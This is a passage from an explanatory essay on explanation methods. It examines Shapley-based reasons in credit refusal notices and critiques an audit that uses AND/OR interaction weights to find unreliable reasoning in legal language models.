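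Shanklin and colleagues find good reasons to use a reference profile close to the approval threshold. A notice has to explain why the lender refused the application instead of approving it, and is partly meant to help the applicant qualify next time. The official commentary also lists comparison with applicants at or slightly above the passing score as one acceptable method. The bank's procedure allows such a reference, but the researchers' illustration uses a much more favourable profile, at the 75th percentile for every feature.

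Dividing joint effects among features is harder to justify. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of available credit add 4 to the log-odds of default, but only when they occur together. Late payments independently add 3, and recent credit inquiries independently add 2.5.

| Factor | Shapley contribution | Drop in log-odds if the applicant corrects only this factor |
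|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| Heavy use of credit | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would name late payments and recent inquiries. The four factors add up to 9.5. Suppose the lender refuses any application with a total above 6. Correcting just one named factor would leave the total at 6.5 or 7, so the lender would still refuse, whereas correcting either unnamed factor would lower it to 5.5 and the lender would approve. If the record of heavy credit use was a mistake, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

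If each factor could take only the applicant's value or the reference value, the logic-based methods would give a different answer. This refusal has two abductive explanations. Both contain the short credit history and the heavy use of credit, and each also contains one of the two factors that the notice names.

Ranking factors by the effect of correcting them one at a time would fix this example but fail in others. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, correcting one of them changes nothing, and such a ranking would give both a score of zero. Shanklin and colleagues therefore leave the treatment of interactions open. A lender that uses Shapley values has to argue that an equal division of joint effects identifies the *principal* reasons, and the mathematics can't supply that argument. (With correlated features, the top reason can also change when the lender retrains the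 model.)

The law requires lenders to state which factors counted, not to explain the network's internal steps. Tests of the model's outputs can in principle identify those factors, so credit notices are one use for which output fidelity may be enough, if the lender has chosen the right comparison.

### Auditing legal judgments

Zhang's group has used AND and OR rules for a more ambitious purpose, to find bad reasoning behind correct answers. *Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment* (2024) audits four language models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, two of them specialised in law. The method works like this:

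1. Two senior legal experts choose ten phrases in the description of a case. The rest of the text stays in place.
2. Sixteen legal experts and volunteers vote on whether each phrase is relevant to the charge, irrelevant, or forbidden. Forbidden phrases usually describe what someone other than the defendant did.
3. The researchers run the model on all 1,024 masked versions of the case and extract AND and OR weights for the charge.
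4. An AND rule counts as reliable if it contains at least one relevant phrase and no forbidden one. The weight of an OR rule is split equally among its phrases, and only the share of the relevant phrases counts as reliable.

In one case, Andy chases Charlie with an axe and bites him, causing a slight injury. Bob then hits Charlie with a shovel and kills him. The legal model SaulLM correctly identified the charge against Andy as assault. The phrases "slightly injured" and "bit" added 0.47 and 0.33 to the score for this charge. But "with a shovel" added 0.93 and "death" subtracted 1.04, although both describe Bob's crime. Only 41.5% of the total absolute weight was reliable.

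The audit covered 100 cases from each of five datasets and found that more than half of the interactions' strength was unreliable. The paper describes this as over half of the "interactions", but the figure measures their strength, not their number. In the individual cases about the wrong person's acts, the unreliable share ranged from about 32% to 68%.

These percentages depend on which list of rules the extraction finds. For the invented "not bad" model, a family of lists reproduces the same scores with the same total weight of 5. If "not" were a relevant phrase and "bad" a forbidden one, then by the audit's definition the list with t = 0 would be 0% reliable and the list with t = 2 would be 60% reliable, for the same model and input.

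The large weight of 0.93 for "with a shovel" also doesn't show that the model confuses Andy with Bob when it can read the whole case. A single-phrase AND weight compares the model's output when only that phrase is visible with its output when all ten phrases are masked. The phrases about Andy's attack are missing from both inputs. With only "with a shovel" visible, the text says that Andy and Bob deceived Charlie and mentions a shovel, but has gaps where the violent acts should be. Even a careful reader might guess from it that Andy was guilty of assault.

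The paper's strongest evidence comes from a simpler test on another case, in which two men rob Andy at knifepoint and the model has to name their crime. SaulLM answered "Robbery" when the text described Andy as a judge, a lawyer or a policeman, but "Not mentioned" when it described him as a volunteer or a programmer. The victim's occupation clearly changed the answer, and no mask could have confused the model because every version used ordinary sentences.

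The audit's measure hardly reflects this failure. Between 81% and 84% of the weight in this case counted as reliable, about twice as much as in the Andy and Bob case, where the answer was correct. One of the rules that the paper links to the changed answer combines the occupation with "a day's work" and "belongings". This rule counts as reliable because "belongings" is a relevant phrase and occupations are classed as irrelevant rather than forbidden.

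Because most rules contain only a few phrases, the paper also infers that the models rely on local patterns instead of long chains of reasoning. But the case studies prompted the models to give the charge in one word, so the result is weak evidence of what a model does when it writes out its reasoning first.

To confirm that a model relied on Bob's shovel when it judged Andy, researchers could start with edits like the change of occupation. They could replace the shovel with a brick, or delete the sentence about Bob, and check whether the score for Andy's charge changes. They could then give the shovel to Andy to check that the model reacts when the weapon is relevant. If the edits to Bob's act changed the score in many cases, this would establish that his act affects the judgment of Andy.

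Finding out how would take an intervention, because the AND and OR weights could be identical for two different errors. The model might assign the shovel to the wrong person, or it might distinguish the two men correctly but let any violent word raise the score for assault. If the first is correct, some activations should represent who held the shovel. Replacing them with activations from a version of the case in which Andy held it should change little, because the model already represents Andy as holding it. If the second is correct, the same activations should still identify Bob as the attacker, and the extra score should come from somewhere else in the network.
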